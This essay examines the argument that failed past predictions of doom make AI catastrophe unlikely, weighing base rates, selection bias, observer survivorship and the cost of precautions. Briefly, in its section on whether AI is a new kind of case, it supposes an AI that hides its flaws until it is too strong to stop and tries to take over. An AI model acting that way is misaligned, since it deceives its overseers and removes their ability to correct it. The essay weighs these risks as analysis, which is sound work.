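# "Nothing ever happens": what failed predictions of doom say about the risk from AI

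## The phrase "nothing ever happens" and the argument it stands for

"Nothing ever happens" is an internet catchphrase for the expectation that predicted upheavals, from wars to market crashes, will not come. People who apply it to artificial intelligence are making the track-record argument. They argue that people have always predicted the end of the world, or ruin by some new machine, and were wrong, so the AI catastrophe that some now warn of is unlikely too. AI catastrophe here means human extinction, or a comparably large and permanent loss, caused by AI.

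### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase developed on /pol/, the politics board of the anonymous message site 4chan. Know Your Meme's *Nothing Ever Happens*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of memes, traces it to at least July 2014, when a user complained that the world was boring and begged God to make something happen. The phrase was the opposite of an older joke, "It's happening", which users posted at each rumour of a great event. In 2021 someone on the board listed Jeffrey Epstein's death, the Covid-19 pandemic and the George Floyd protests as "happenings" that had come to nothing. Evidently, even a pandemic that kills millions can count as nothing if the world looks much the same afterwards.

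In April 2024 the phrase became a betting joke. After Iran's defence minister announced an attack on Israel, a user of X posted a picture of a muscular man at a casino table, with the phrase on his shirt and the caption "I'm all in". Iran attacked eight days later, and the user was soon joking about being massively in debt, according to the Daily Dot. The joke surged that August, according to Know Your Meme's *All In on Nothing Happens* (2024), after a further Iranian attack did not come when expected and stock markets rebounded from a sharp fall.

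By then the phrase could be a joke, a forecasting habit or an argument. The Daily Dot notes that people who post the joke may know they are wrong, and that some post it sarcastically to mock those who shrug at impending doom. The forecasting habit is to predict that nothing much will change whenever the news suggests an upheaval. That prediction is usually right, and the blogger Scott Alexander wrote a 2022 essay about the harm done on the rare occasions when it is wrong. The argument about AI is more ambitious than the joke or the habit, because it offers a reason to doubt a danger that nobody has yet faced.

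### The argument and its two versions

Written out, the track-record argument runs:

1. People have repeatedly predicted that some event or technology would bring catastrophe.
2. Those predictions failed.
3. The prediction of AI catastrophe is another of the same kind.
4. So AI catastrophe is improbable.

One version of the argument rests on the fact that the world has never ended, so every past prediction of extinction or of the collapse of civilisation has failed. Another version rests on the claim that fears of new technology prove exaggerated. There are far more cases of this kind, such as the alarms over writing, railways and radio, but few of them were about extinction. The conclusion is also weaker, because an exaggerated fear can still be partly justified. Someone who thinks that a 10 percent estimate of extinction is ten times too high still puts the chance at 1 percent.

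Writers often slide from one version to the other within a paragraph, so it helps to look at which examples each of them uses.

### Who makes it, and with which examples

Yann LeCun, then of Meta, made the technology version of the argument before a live audience in Toronto on 22 June 2023. He and Melanie Mitchell were debating against the resolution that AI research and development poses an existential threat; Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023) lists Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio on the other side. LeCun said that Socrates opposed writing because he thought people would lose their memory, that the Catholic Church opposed the printing press for fear of losing control of its dogma, and that people once thought passengers could not breathe on a train going 50 kilometres an hour. When Bengio objected that AI is unprecedented because it could design improved copies of itself, LeCun answered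 that people had made the same argument about computers 50 years earlier.

None of LeCun's older examples is a fear of extinction, and the Church was arguably right about the printing press. His answer to Bengio is stronger. "This time is different" is the natural reply to any record of failed predictions, and LeCun argues that people said it the other times too.

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had published a similar case that month on the firm's site, a16z, under the title "Why AI Will Save the World". He wrote that every new technology that matters, from electric lighting to cars, radio and the internet, "has sparked a moral panic". He conceded that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes, and that a panic does not prove there is nothing to worry about. His argument against the risk of extinction rests on the claim that AI is not alive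 and so has no goals and no wish to kill anyone. He uses the history of panics to explain why people are afraid, so the history alone gives little reason to dismiss the risk to a reader who rejects his view of what AI is.

James A. Lewis went further in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He put AI at the end of a long line of panics and argued that every one had been mistaken. In 1964 the *New Republic* announced an age of famine, but widespread obesity followed. In the early 1970s others thought the earth could not sustain 4 billion people, and it now has 8 billion. Lewis also cites a pundit who said in 2019 that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions in a short time. By Lewis's count, Covid-19 killed 7 million over three years. That case fits the claim that fears prove exaggerated, but not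 his further claim that none of the catastrophes on his list occurred, since a pandemic did arrive almost at once.

Lewis makes a large exception for nuclear weapons, which he holds did pose an existential risk. So by his own account, a technology can be as dangerous as people feared even if the predicted doom doesn't come. Premise 2 of the argument, which is about what happened, therefore does not by itself establish how dangerous anything was.

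The libertarian magazine Reason (2023) explicitly argued that past failed predictions of doom suggest taking fears of AI "with a grain of salt". Its examples were the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who predicted hundreds of millions of famine deaths in the 1970s; S. Dillon Ripley of the Smithsonian Institution, who expected 75 percent of animal species to vanish before 2000; and the geologist Colin Campbell, who in 2002 put peak oil around 2022 and thought human extinction might follow. A list like this can support roughly that conclusion, but not Lewis's stronger one.

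The political scientist John Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, argued from the other version, about the end of the world. His first case is a British prime minister's forecast, after the First World War, that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. After the Second World War, H. G. Wells declared that the end of everything we call life was "close at hand", the diplomat Joseph Grew thought a war with the Soviet Union was as certain as anything in this world, and the historian Arnold Toynbee saw no sign that the sequence of ever greater wars had reached its climax. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau thought the world was heading for a nuclear third world war that nobody could stop. *The Fate of the Earth*, a 1982 bestseller, held that humanity would soon have to choose between abolishing nuclear weapons and oblivion.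 Humanity has neither abolished them nor been destroyed, and the Cold War ended with scarcely a shot fired.

Mueller compares these failed predictions with the current claim that AI has a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity in the next decade. He doesn't name anyone who makes this claim, but nine days earlier Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had posted almost the same claim. Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans and that he personally put this at ">10% within the next decade". *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), quotes the post in full but rejects the fear behind it. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which over half gave at least a 10 percent chance to extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity.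 The survey question covered more than extinction and set no ten-year limit, so this figure is not an estimate of the same risk as Hubinger's.

Mueller's comparison has a weakness. Wells, Grew and Morgenthau presented their predictions as near-certainties, and they were wrong, but someone who says "more than 10 percent" may well think that humanity will probably survive the decade. Mueller recognizes this difference but finds such a forecast too convenient, since a forecaster who says 10 percent can claim afterwards to have been 90 percent right.

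*The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, by Ben Landau-Taylor (Palladium, April 2026), is the most careful recent statement of the argument. He finds no popular fear before 1918 that technology would destroy civilisation. Medieval and early modern Christians expected the Last Judgment, but it was to bring a permanent utopia. Some Victorian intellectuals worried that coal would run out, but they made almost no impression on the public. After the First World War the fear suddenly became widespread. Mueller quotes a speech that Stanley Baldwin gave in a 1932 disarmament debate, and Landau-Taylor's longer extract shows that Baldwin was talking about aircraft. Bombers did burn cities in the Second World War, but civilisation survived. Landau-Taylor estimates that the war killed around 7 percent of Europe's people, about the same share as the Thirty Years' War.

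Landau-Taylor writes that people should judge each prediction on its own reasoning, apart from the trend, and he does not conclude that AI is safe. He uses the trend to set a standard of proof. Because the public has such a large appetite for stories of technological doom, he argues, readers should insist on a complete argument and reject one that is missing critical steps. This is a more defensible use of the record than Lewis's, though it gives no probability.

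### The argument in numbers

A forecaster needs a base rate to estimate a probability from the record. The base rate is how often something happened in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class, and it serves as a starting estimate. An insurer estimating the chance that a house will burn down this year counts fires among similar houses before looking at the wiring in this one. For AI, the proposed reference class is past predictions of doom, none of which came true.

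Zero successes do not imply zero chance, as anyone who has driven for years without an accident should know. The standard way to handle such a count is the rule of succession, from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Suppose that every prediction in the class has the same unknown chance *p* of coming true, and that at the outset every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Each failure shifts weight towards the low values. After *n* failures and no success, the weight on each value is proportional to (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the average of *p* under those weights is:

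∫ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* ÷ ∫ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/(*n* + 2)

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. That average is the chance for the next prediction.

| Failed predictions in the class | Chance that the next one comes true |
|---|---|
| 6 | 12.5% |
| 20 | 4.5% |
| 50 | 1.9% |
| 200 | 0.5% |

The bottom row shows the strongest form of the track-record argument. After 200 failed predictions of doom, someone who knows nothing about AI except that people predict doom from it should start with a probability of about 0.5 percent, a twentieth of the 10 percent that Mueller argues against. Anyone who gives the higher figure needs a reason for the difference.

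The failures are hard to count. Mueller quotes six predictions, for which the rule gives 12.5 percent, more than the estimate he finds extravagant. A sceptic can easily collect more quotations, but the rule assumes that the cases are independent, and most quotations aren't. If 200 people predicted a nuclear war between the same two powers in the same decades, they would all be right or all be wrong, so they count as something closer to one case than to 200. Landau-Taylor opens with four kinds of doom that were predicted before AI doom: nuclear war, pollution with the exhaustion of resources, overpopulation, and global warming. If we count those four instead, the rule gives one in six. That figure shouldn't be taken seriously either, because Laplace's starting assumption gives the very first prediction of doom a 50 percent chance, which is absurdly high, and with only four cases the answer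 still depends mostly on that assumption. A more sceptical starting assumption would lower the estimate in every row of the table.

The rule also works only if the cases are similar enough for a single *p* to cover all of them. This is premise 3, which Bengio disputed in Toronto. If a machine that can improve its own design differs from a railway in ways that affect the risk of extinction, the railway's record does not apply to it, however many railways there were. Critics also object that such lists include only the fears that came to nothing. If they are right, the count of zero successes is itself in doubt.

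Even if all the assumptions hold, a 0.5 percent chance is small but not negligible. If that is the chance that all 8 billion people die, the expected loss is 40 million lives.

### What a warning is worth as evidence

The rule of succession treats the AI warning as one more draw from an urn. But people also form views about AI by looking at AI itself. For them, the record of past warnings matters only for how far a new warning should move their existing estimate. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. They update by multiplying their odds by this ratio.

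Suppose someone's initial estimate is 5 percent, or odds of 1 to 19. If people predict doom equally often whether or not the danger is real, the ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 5 percent. If they raise the alarm over 90 percent of catastrophic technologies and 30 percent of harmless ones, the ratio is 3, the odds become 3 to 19, and the estimate rises to about 14 percent.

The sceptics' strongest arguments concern this ratio. Landau-Taylor says the public has an appetite for doom, Lewis remarks that frightening stories draw the larger audience, and Andreessen charges that some experts are paid to be alarmed. All three are reasons to think that warnings would appear whether or not there was a danger, which would put the ratio near 1. The list of failed predictions is weaker support for this than it seems, because even informative warnings about a rare event can be mostly false. If only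 one technology in 200 were catastrophic, and people raised the alarm at the rates just given, about 98.5 percent of alarms would be false.

If people warn equally often whether or not the danger is real, the ratio is 1, and a person who started at 5 percent should stay there. A warning would lower the estimate only if the ratio were below 1, meaning that people warn less often when the danger is real, and neither Mueller nor the others argue that. A poor record is a reason to give the warning no weight, but it isn't evidence of safety. Someone who reached 5 percent because an expert sounded worried therefore has reason to return to their earlier estimate. But if they reached it by studying how AI systems behave, they have no reason to change it unless the sceptic can show that AI belongs in the same reference class as the predictions that failed.

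## How to check the record of failed predictions

Someone reading a list of failed predictions can check how its compiler chose the cases, whether the predictions really failed, whether anyone could have recorded a successful prediction, and whether AI resembles the cases.

### How were the cases chosen?

Kings and queens once feared that revolutions would start in coffee houses, and the blogger algon33 notes that LeCun has compared the fear of AI doom to the fear of coffee. In 2024, Scott Alexander named this kind of argument the "coffeepocalypse" and summarized it as the claim that someone once worried about a thing that didn't happen, so AI catastrophe won't happen either. He joked that the same logic would make AI a fish if someone had wrongly denied that halibut are fish.

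Alexander's serious objection is that a list of neglected dangers is just as easy to write. People worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol, the painkiller OxyContin and the tensions in Europe before 1914. To use past panics as a rule of thumb, a sceptic would have to show that panics are more common than neglected dangers, and Alexander doubts that anyone has. He admits that his own side argues the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has pointed out that Ernest Rutherford declared nuclear chain reactions impossible less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to make one. That story is no more evidence about superintelligence than the past panic over coffee is.

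How much evidence an example provides depends on how it was chosen. If someone picked a past fear at random and it turned out to be groundless, that would be slight evidence that most fears are groundless. But someone who looks for a groundless fear will find one whether such fears make up 90 percent of the total or 10 percent.

LeCun and Andreessen drew their examples from technologies that people still use, such as printing, trains and electric light. Such lists never include airships, because the people who thought them too dangerous for mass transport were right. The lists also leave out the food additives that turned out to cause cancer. Selecting only safe cases narrows the premise from "people overestimate the risks of new technologies" to "people overestimate the risks of technologies that turned out to be safe". Anyone who applies the narrower premise to AI has assumed that AI will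 turn out to be safe, which is what they set out to prove.

The best reply is that few technologies were safe at first. Engines caught fire many times before engineers learned to add firewalls and fire suppression. On this view, the list of safe technologies is long because people fix what they build, and they can fix AI too. This is better than the list alone because it explains the pattern, but it only works where people survive the first failures and notice them. The selection objection is also weak against the version of the argument about the end of the world, because no prediction of human extinction has come true for Mueller to leave off his list.

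A full count of past warnings about technology would settle much of this, but nobody seems to have made one. People worried about AI have asked for such a dataset, including whether the people who raised each alarm were also building the technology. Two partial counts exist, both about health and the environment.

The sociologist Allan Mazur used a fairer sample, drawn from Edward Lawless's earlier list of public controversies over technology between 1948 and 1971. Mazur went back to 31 of them with decades of hindsight and, according to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book, judged 18 warnings valid and 13 mistaken. Lawless had chosen the cases because they were controversial, before the outcomes of many were known, so the list is less likely to favour cases that proved safe. Warnings that came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were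 true more than twice as often as those from officials or citizen advocates. Hyped warnings were no more and no less likely to be valid than others, so the hype around AI risk is a poor reason to believe in it or to dismiss it.

The larger count began with the sceptics' own examples. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, collected 88 cases in which critics said that regulators had acted on a false alarm. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a later chapter for the European Environment Agency, list how they classified each one:

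| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| Scientists had not settled the question | 32 |
| People raised an alarm, but no regulator acted | 11 |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 |
| Acting against one risk could create another | 6 |
| Regulators acted on a false alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms were the 1976 swine flu, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a blight of American corn. They don't show that only 4 warnings in 88 are false, because the cases came mostly from a few books by critics of regulation and so are a sample of warnings that had already been called false. A false alarm also counted only if regulators acted on it and later evidence gave high confidence that there was no such risk. The claim that the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine causes autism is therefore among the 11 alarms without regulation, though large studies found no link.

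Louis Anthony Cox (2007) argued more damagingly, in *Regulatory False Positives*, that the study counted highly uncertain risks as real, for instance by treating a statistical association as a proven cause. If he is right, 28 is too high. But the 28 include ozone depletion and lung cancer from second-hand smoke, which are hard to dismiss, so some of the sceptics' lists of false alarms evidently included real risks.

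Neither count gives the likelihood ratio of a warning, because neither includes the technologies that nobody warned about. The cases undermine the claim that fears of technology nearly always prove groundless, but they do not change the record on extinction, because almost none of them involves a threat to civilisation.

### Did the predictions fail?

In *The Doomers Were Right* (October 2025), algon33 argues that many of the warnings on the usual lists of failed predictions came true. By his account, machines put textile workers out of work, and books led people to memorise less, as Socrates feared. Television and the internet damaged people's ability to read complex works, and coffee houses bred revolutions. He concedes that the forecasters got many details wrong and that most of these changes were worth having.

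His critics replied that he had picked his cases as selectively as the sceptics pick theirs, and that social change is different from the end of the world. They are right that his essay contains no successful prediction of extinction. But their reply also weakens LeCun's argument, which relied on some of the same cases. If social change has no bearing on extinction, then neither does the warning about the decline of memorisation, whether it was right or wrong.

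Other predictions failed because people acted on them. In his Palladium essay, Landau-Taylor counts *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book that warned of exhausted resources and runaway pollution, among the failed prophecies. He credits industry with solving the pollution problem, but he also reports that most wealthy countries mandated the clean-up during the 1970s, and that manufacturers replaced the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The book warned of what would happen if emissions kept growing, so the warning isn't refuted if governments cut them.

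In a passage he wrote for *Memetic Judo #1*, Will Petillo looks only at predictions of doom that many relevant experts supported. He judges the prediction about overpopulation false, and considers the ozone hole, climate change and nuclear war real dangers that cooperation has so far wholly or partly averted. Petillo was working from memory, and he overstates his case when he calls these threats to human existence, because climate change or a nuclear war could kill an enormous number of people and still leave survivors.

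"We acted in time" can excuse almost any failed prediction. One way to test that excuse is to look at cases where people didn't act. In 1976 a new strain of flu infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole American population. Hansen and Tickner report that only 40 million of 200 million people got the vaccine, yet the epidemic never came. Vaccinating a fifth of the population can hardly explain that, so the prediction was wrong.

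The millennium bug is harder to judge. Many computers stored years as two digits, and programmers spent more than a decade repairing software that might fail in 2000. Sceptics say that countries that did little to prepare also escaped serious trouble. Defenders of the repairs answer that those countries had fewer computers, or used Western software that someone else had already repaired. The fault was real, and anyone could confirm it by setting an affected computer's clock forward. It is much less clear whether it would have brought down power grids and banks without the repairs.

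Heeded warnings are mildly reassuring to someone betting on whether AI catastrophe will happen, because they show that people sometimes respond in time. They also give anyone deciding whether to respond a reason to take warnings about AI seriously.

Sceptics also say that people who warn about AI have already raised false alarms. The journalist Kevin Roose has said that the public is starting to discount their predictions because new systems keep coming out and the world hasn't ended. One writer who shares the worry about AI asked on X for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had since proved false, and judged that nobody supplied one. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and many of them were on the writer's side. The replies included an unconfirmed report that the protest group StopAI had once said that any model above a certain size, which existing models had already passed,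 risked extinction. Other people cited OpenAI's delay in releasing its early model GPT-2, but the company was concerned then about misinformation and similar misuse.

So there is little evidence for the charge of crying wolf, but this is partly because few people have given dates that could pass. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's pioneers, predicted in 2023 that AI smarter than humans would arrive within 5 to 20 years, so his prediction can't be proven wrong until 2043. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of the view that AI will kill everyone, avoids giving dates. Landau-Taylor observes in Palladium that careful writers about doom have always described possible scenarios, so events never publicly prove them wrong. The absence of failed predictions is not evidence of good forecasting when the predictions could not have failed.

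### Could anyone have recorded a success?

The philosopher Bertrand Russell told Playboy in 1963 that the human race might well be extinct before the end of the century. Ronald Bailey (2023), in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, opens his account of mistaken doomsayers with that prediction. If Russell had been right, nobody would have survived to record his prediction as a success. This effect, called observer survivorship, applies to every prediction of extinction.

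In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) described the problem for natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. Scientists estimate these risks from how often the events have happened. But nobody would be left to count an event that killed everyone, so they argued that such estimates are systematically too low. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* extends the point to people who predict the end of the world, who may be very good at it even though we can't tell from their record.

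An example shows how much depends on this. Suppose humanity has survived ten centuries, and the risk of extinction in each century was either 1 percent or 50 percent. The chance of surviving all ten is:

- at 1 percent: 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904
- at 50 percent: 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.00098

Dividing one by the other gives a likelihood ratio of about 926 to 1 in favour of the low risk. Someone who began with even odds should now be about 99.9 percent sure that the risk is low.

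Now suppose we treat survival as guaranteed, because only survivors can ask the question. The chance that an observer finds ten survived centuries is then 1 in either case, so the ratio is 1 and the person stays at even odds. If this treatment is right, a thousand years of failed prophecies carry no information about the risk of extinction.

Several writers reject this argument. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) argues that survivorship does not bias estimates from the historical record in the way its proponents claim. Toby Crisford makes a similar case in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, and he explained it with a coin in a comment on *Don’t Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*. In his example, each person flips a coin of unknown bias hundreds of times and, if heads ever comes up, paints a blue tile red with some fixed probability. Heads stands for a catastrophe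 and a red tile for extinction. People whose tile stays blue will on average have seen fewer heads than the coin's bias would suggest. They should still estimate the bias by counting heads in the usual way, because a blue tile is also more likely if the coin rarely lands heads, and the two effects cancel.

The post's author answered that people can see a red tile, whereas nobody can observe their own extinction. That is true, but the argument still fails. If 1,000 planets each face a 1 percent risk of extinction per century and another 1,000 face a 50 percent risk, then after ten centuries about 904 of the safer planets and about one of the dangerous planets will still have inhabitants. Everyone still alive will find a record of survival, but nearly all of them will live on the safer planets, so they would be right to conclude that their own planet is probably one of those.

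Ordinary updating therefore looks correct, and the sceptic may count survival as evidence, but only about dangers that were present at the time. If nuclear weapons had carried a 1 percent risk of human extinction every year, humanity would still have had a 45 percent chance of surviving the roughly 80 years since their invention. Survival therefore favours an annual risk of 0.01 percent over one of 1 percent by only about 2 to 1. People have not yet lived with an AI that could overpower humanity, so their survival so far is not evidence about that danger.

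Survivorship also doesn't explain the many failed predictions that would have left witnesses. If the famines Ehrlich predicted for the 1970s had happened, billions of people would remember them. Landau-Taylor's essay in Palladium describes a 1930 novel by Olaf Stapledon in which poison gas kills everyone in Europe and the remaining nations carry on. A sceptic could drop every prediction of extinction and still have a long list of failures. But the disasters on that list are less similar to extinction by AI, and a sceptic who counts wars and famines must also count the forecasts that came true, such as the bombing of cities from the air.

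### Is AI a new kind of case?

In Toronto, Bengio said that AI is unprecedented because it could design improved copies of itself, and LeCun replied that people had said the same of computers. LeCun's reply has good support. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* describes how Norbert Wiener, a pioneer of computer science, warned that as machines came to operate at a "higher and higher psychological level", the machine rule foreseen by the Victorian writer Samuel Butler was drawing nearer. Newspapers took Wiener seriously, partly because he was an expert.

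Yet Wiener's computers could not design their successors, so the decades in which they did no great harm did not test Bengio's claim. Those decades are evidence against anyone who thought the danger was close, but poor evidence about what happens once machines can do such work.

Every technology is new in some respect, so a sceptic is right to dismiss novelty alone as a reason to fear AI. The important question is whether AI lacks what made earlier technologies turn out well. Engines and many other machines turned out well because people could repair them after a failure. A fire might destroy a city, but the survivors could rebuild it and change the rules. According to Palladium's summary, Yudkowsky thinks people must get the goals of a superhuman AI exactly right on the first try. If he is right, the history of engines is little reassurance, because a failure would leave nobody to make the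 repairs.

Sceptics doubt that a first failure would be final, because the AI would need a very large advantage over people, on computers that people can build, and would have to defeat the other AI systems still working for people. A commenter on *Memetic Judo #1* adds that new machines tend to break down when first run at full power, so an AI trying to take over the world might crash for some trivial reason, such as a table in its memory filling up. Such failures would warn people and give them time for repairs, unless the AI had learned to hide its flaws until it was too strong to stop. These arguments are reasonable, but they are about how AI works, so a sceptic who needs them can no longer rest the case on the record of failed predictions.

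People have feared an irreparable first failure before, and in two cases nothing happened. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because he believed it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Leading physicists had examined the question and agreed that there was no danger. AI researchers have reached no such agreement, and many put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 10 percent or more. The other case is "grey goo", the fear that tiny self-copying machines would consume everything. Around 2005, campaigners for strict controls on nanotechnology expected the necessary technology within about ten years, but engineers never built it. This is probably the sceptic's best precedent, because some of the same people, including Yudkowsky, went on to warn about AI. It is a reason to doubt that a dangerous technology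 will arrive on schedule, but it can't show that the technology would have been harmless.

Technology's growing power to destroy also makes old cases a poor guide to new ones. *Memetic Judo #1* credits the AI safety campaigner Connor Leahy with the idea of a technology's "blast radius". A sword can do more damage than a club, an exploding TNT factory can flatten a city block, and a nuclear arsenal can level many cities. If the largest possible accident keeps growing, it will eventually take in the whole Earth. Landau-Taylor accepts in Palladium that the power to destroy grows over time and that the world is surely closer to such a catastrophe than it was in 1918, but he adds that it could be five years away or five hundred. He also points out that new weapons such as tanks and aircraft probably caused less than a tenth of the deaths in the Second World War, so actual destruction can lag far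 behind what technology makes possible. Still, if that power is growing, a rule that assigns every prediction of doom the same chance of coming true will tend to understate the chance for later ones.

How strange a catastrophe seems also depends on what a person has lived through. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, says that someone aged 50 in 1945 had seen far more upheaval than a 50-year-old American has today. That person had seen centuries-old empires collapse, Communism rise, cars, radio and tanks arrive, and wars fought on an unprecedented scale. Others replied that today's 50-year-old has seen the Soviet Union fall, the internet spread and Covid-19 shut down much of the world. Shlegeris is probably right that the earlier generation saw more, and this is a good reason to distrust the feeling that the future will be much like the present, although that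 generation also saw civilisation survive these upheavals.

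## How to use a rule that is almost always right

Someone who has checked the record may still reasonably conclude that predictions of doom nearly always fail. Scott Alexander's "Heuristics That Almost Always Work", a February 2022 essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, is about how people misuse heuristics, or rules of thumb, that are right about 99.9 percent of the time.

### The futurist and the volcano

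One of Alexander's characters is a futurist who denies every predicted upheaval. He says that cars won't fly, cryptocurrency won't replace the dollar, and the country won't become a dictatorship. He ends up with the best record of any forecaster, because everyone else occasionally falls for hype. But an employer could get the same predictions from a rock carved with "NOTHING EVER CHANGES OR IS INTERESTING".

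Another story shows the harm. A queen rules an island whose volcano has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting in any year, whatever happened the year before. Some of her experts study the lava and the smell of the sulphur, and occasionally tell her that something looks odd. Others secretly consult a rock with the words "THE VOLCANO IS NOT ERUPTING" and always tell her that all is well. Because the queen punishes false alarms and promotes confident experts, after 500 years only those who consult the rock are left, and then the volcano erupts and kills everyone.

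The followers of the rock will probably have a perfect record for five centuries without ever looking at the volcano, because the chance that "no" is the right answer in all 500 years is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61 percent. Over a 40-year career, the chance is 96 percent. An honest expert who raises a false alarm in one quiet year out of 50 has only about a 45 percent chance of avoiding false alarms for a whole career of that length. A queen who promotes people on their records will therefore mostly promote people who don't look. Even after 500 correct answers, the risk of an eruption in year 501 is still 1 in 1,000.

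Alexander lists "This potential threat won't destroy the world" among such rules and says they are all almost always true, so the essay gives no reason to think that AI catastrophe is likely. He objects to experts who secretly repeat the rule while claiming to have looked at the evidence, because they make everyone else too certain. In his example, someone is 99.9 percent sure that something won't happen, hears several experts agree, and becomes 99.999 percent sure. If the experts were only repeating the rule, that person should have stayed at 99.9 percent.

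The two figures are far apart as odds. Moving from 999 to 1 to 99,999 to 1 takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 100. Suppose an expert who examines threats would give reassurance about 90 percent of the harmless ones and 30 percent of the dangerous ones. That expert's reassurance has a ratio of 3, and five such experts judging independently would supply a combined ratio of 3⁵ = 243, more than enough. Five experts who always repeat the rule would give the same reassurance about every threat, so their combined ratio is 1. The person has learned nothing from them but now treats a 1 in 1,000 danger as a 1 in 100,000 danger.

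LeCun, Andreessen and Lewis all cite the record of past panics, so a reader reassured by all three has mostly heard the same argument three times. A reader alarmed by several people who took their 10 percent estimate of the risk from one another has likewise mostly heard one estimate.

### How accurate is the rule?

In *Rock is Strong*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied to Alexander that he very much doubts the 99.9 percent figure. He thinks the futurist would lose as soon as anyone kept score, and says the futurist's score would explode at the first real upheaval. That is true only of logarithmic scoring, where giving zero chance to something that happens brings an infinite penalty. Forecasters often use the Brier score, where the penalty is the squared difference between the probability they gave and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so one miss can't add more than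 1. If only one predicted upheaval in 1,000 happened, the futurist's average would be 0.001, practically the same as that of someone who gave each of them a 0.1 percent chance.

Mowshowitz's better objection is that upheavals are more common than that. Countries have collapsed into dictatorship, cryptocurrency has become a large business, and a mob has attacked the US Congress. If one predicted upheaval in ten comes true, the futurist averages 0.1, and anyone who can tell which upheavals are more likely will beat him. The futurist's rule is also unclear. It could mean that there will be no American dictatorship this year, or that no country of at least five million people will become a dictatorship over the next ten years, which is a much riskier forecast.

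The objection applies to predictions of doom as well. Laplace's rule of succession gives the next prediction a 0.1 percent chance of coming true only after 998 independent failures. Nobody has shown that there have been close to that many independent predictions of the end of the world. A sceptic may have other arguments for being 99.9 percent confident that the next one will fail, but the number of past failures alone doesn't justify it.

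Mowshowitz also thinks listeners are mostly to blame for false confidence, since anyone who knows the rule should expect experts to agree with it. If an expert told him, unasked, that a very unlikely claim was false, he would probably become slightly less sure that it was false, because something must have prompted the expert to say so.

Mowshowitz also blames the queen. She asked for warnings and then punished people for giving them, so her advisers had reason to give the same answer whatever they suspected. He suggests that she judge a warning by whether it was justified at the time, and become suspicious if many years pass without one. She could also have three departments check the volcano without talking to each other, or secretly dump something strange-smelling beside it and see who reports it. The last idea would test the experts directly, because an adviser who still reports that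 all is well is plainly not checking.

### What a false alarm costs

Alexander also describes a port weatherman who always says there won't be a hurricane, until one comes and many people die. Mowshowitz defends the weatherman because other forecasters' warnings had kept ships in harbour, though nobody had shown that those forecasters could predict hurricanes. He argues that ships should sail if the chance of a hurricane is only 2 percent even after a warning. He concedes that a 20 percent chance would be different, and that "the calculation looks very different" if the hurricane stands for an unsafe AI or an engineered plague that kills everyone.

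A precaution is worth taking if it saves more, on average, than it costs. The table below shows the calculation with invented figures. In the port, keeping the ships in harbour costs $1 million and a hurricane would destroy $20 million of ships, so a warning is worth heeding if the chance of a hurricane is above 5 percent. For extinction, the figures are 8 billion lives, valued at a deliberately low $1 million each, and precautions that cost $1 trillion.

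| Danger | Chance | Loss | Share of loss that precautions prevent | Average saving | Cost of precautions | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane, vague warning | 2% | $20 million | All | $0.4 million | $1 million | No |
| Hurricane, better warning | 20% | $20 million | All | $4 million | $1 million | Yes |
| Extinction, effective precautions | 0.1% | $8,000 trillion | All | $8 trillion | $1 trillion | Yes |
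| Extinction, weak precautions | 0.1% | $8,000 trillion | One tenth | $0.8 trillion | $1 trillion | No |

In both extinction rows, the sceptic has a 99.9 percent chance of being right. Even then, a precaution that works is worth a trillion dollars, so being almost certainly right is not enough to justify taking no precautions.

In the last row, the sceptic has a better argument, that a particular precaution would achieve too little. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about panics that do nothing useful even though the danger is real. The multiplication is easy to abuse, because a large enough loss can make a precaution look worthwhile at almost any invented probability. Anyone using it needs a reason for the figure in the "Chance" column.

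### One event or many

A rule's accuracy means little until we know how often people apply it. A former lifeguard commented under Mowshowitz's post that he had checked the pool every 15 to 30 seconds, and that the chance of someone drowning at any one check was about 1 in 100,000. "Nobody is drowning" was therefore right 99.999 percent of the time, but he and his colleagues still had to rescue a few people every summer.

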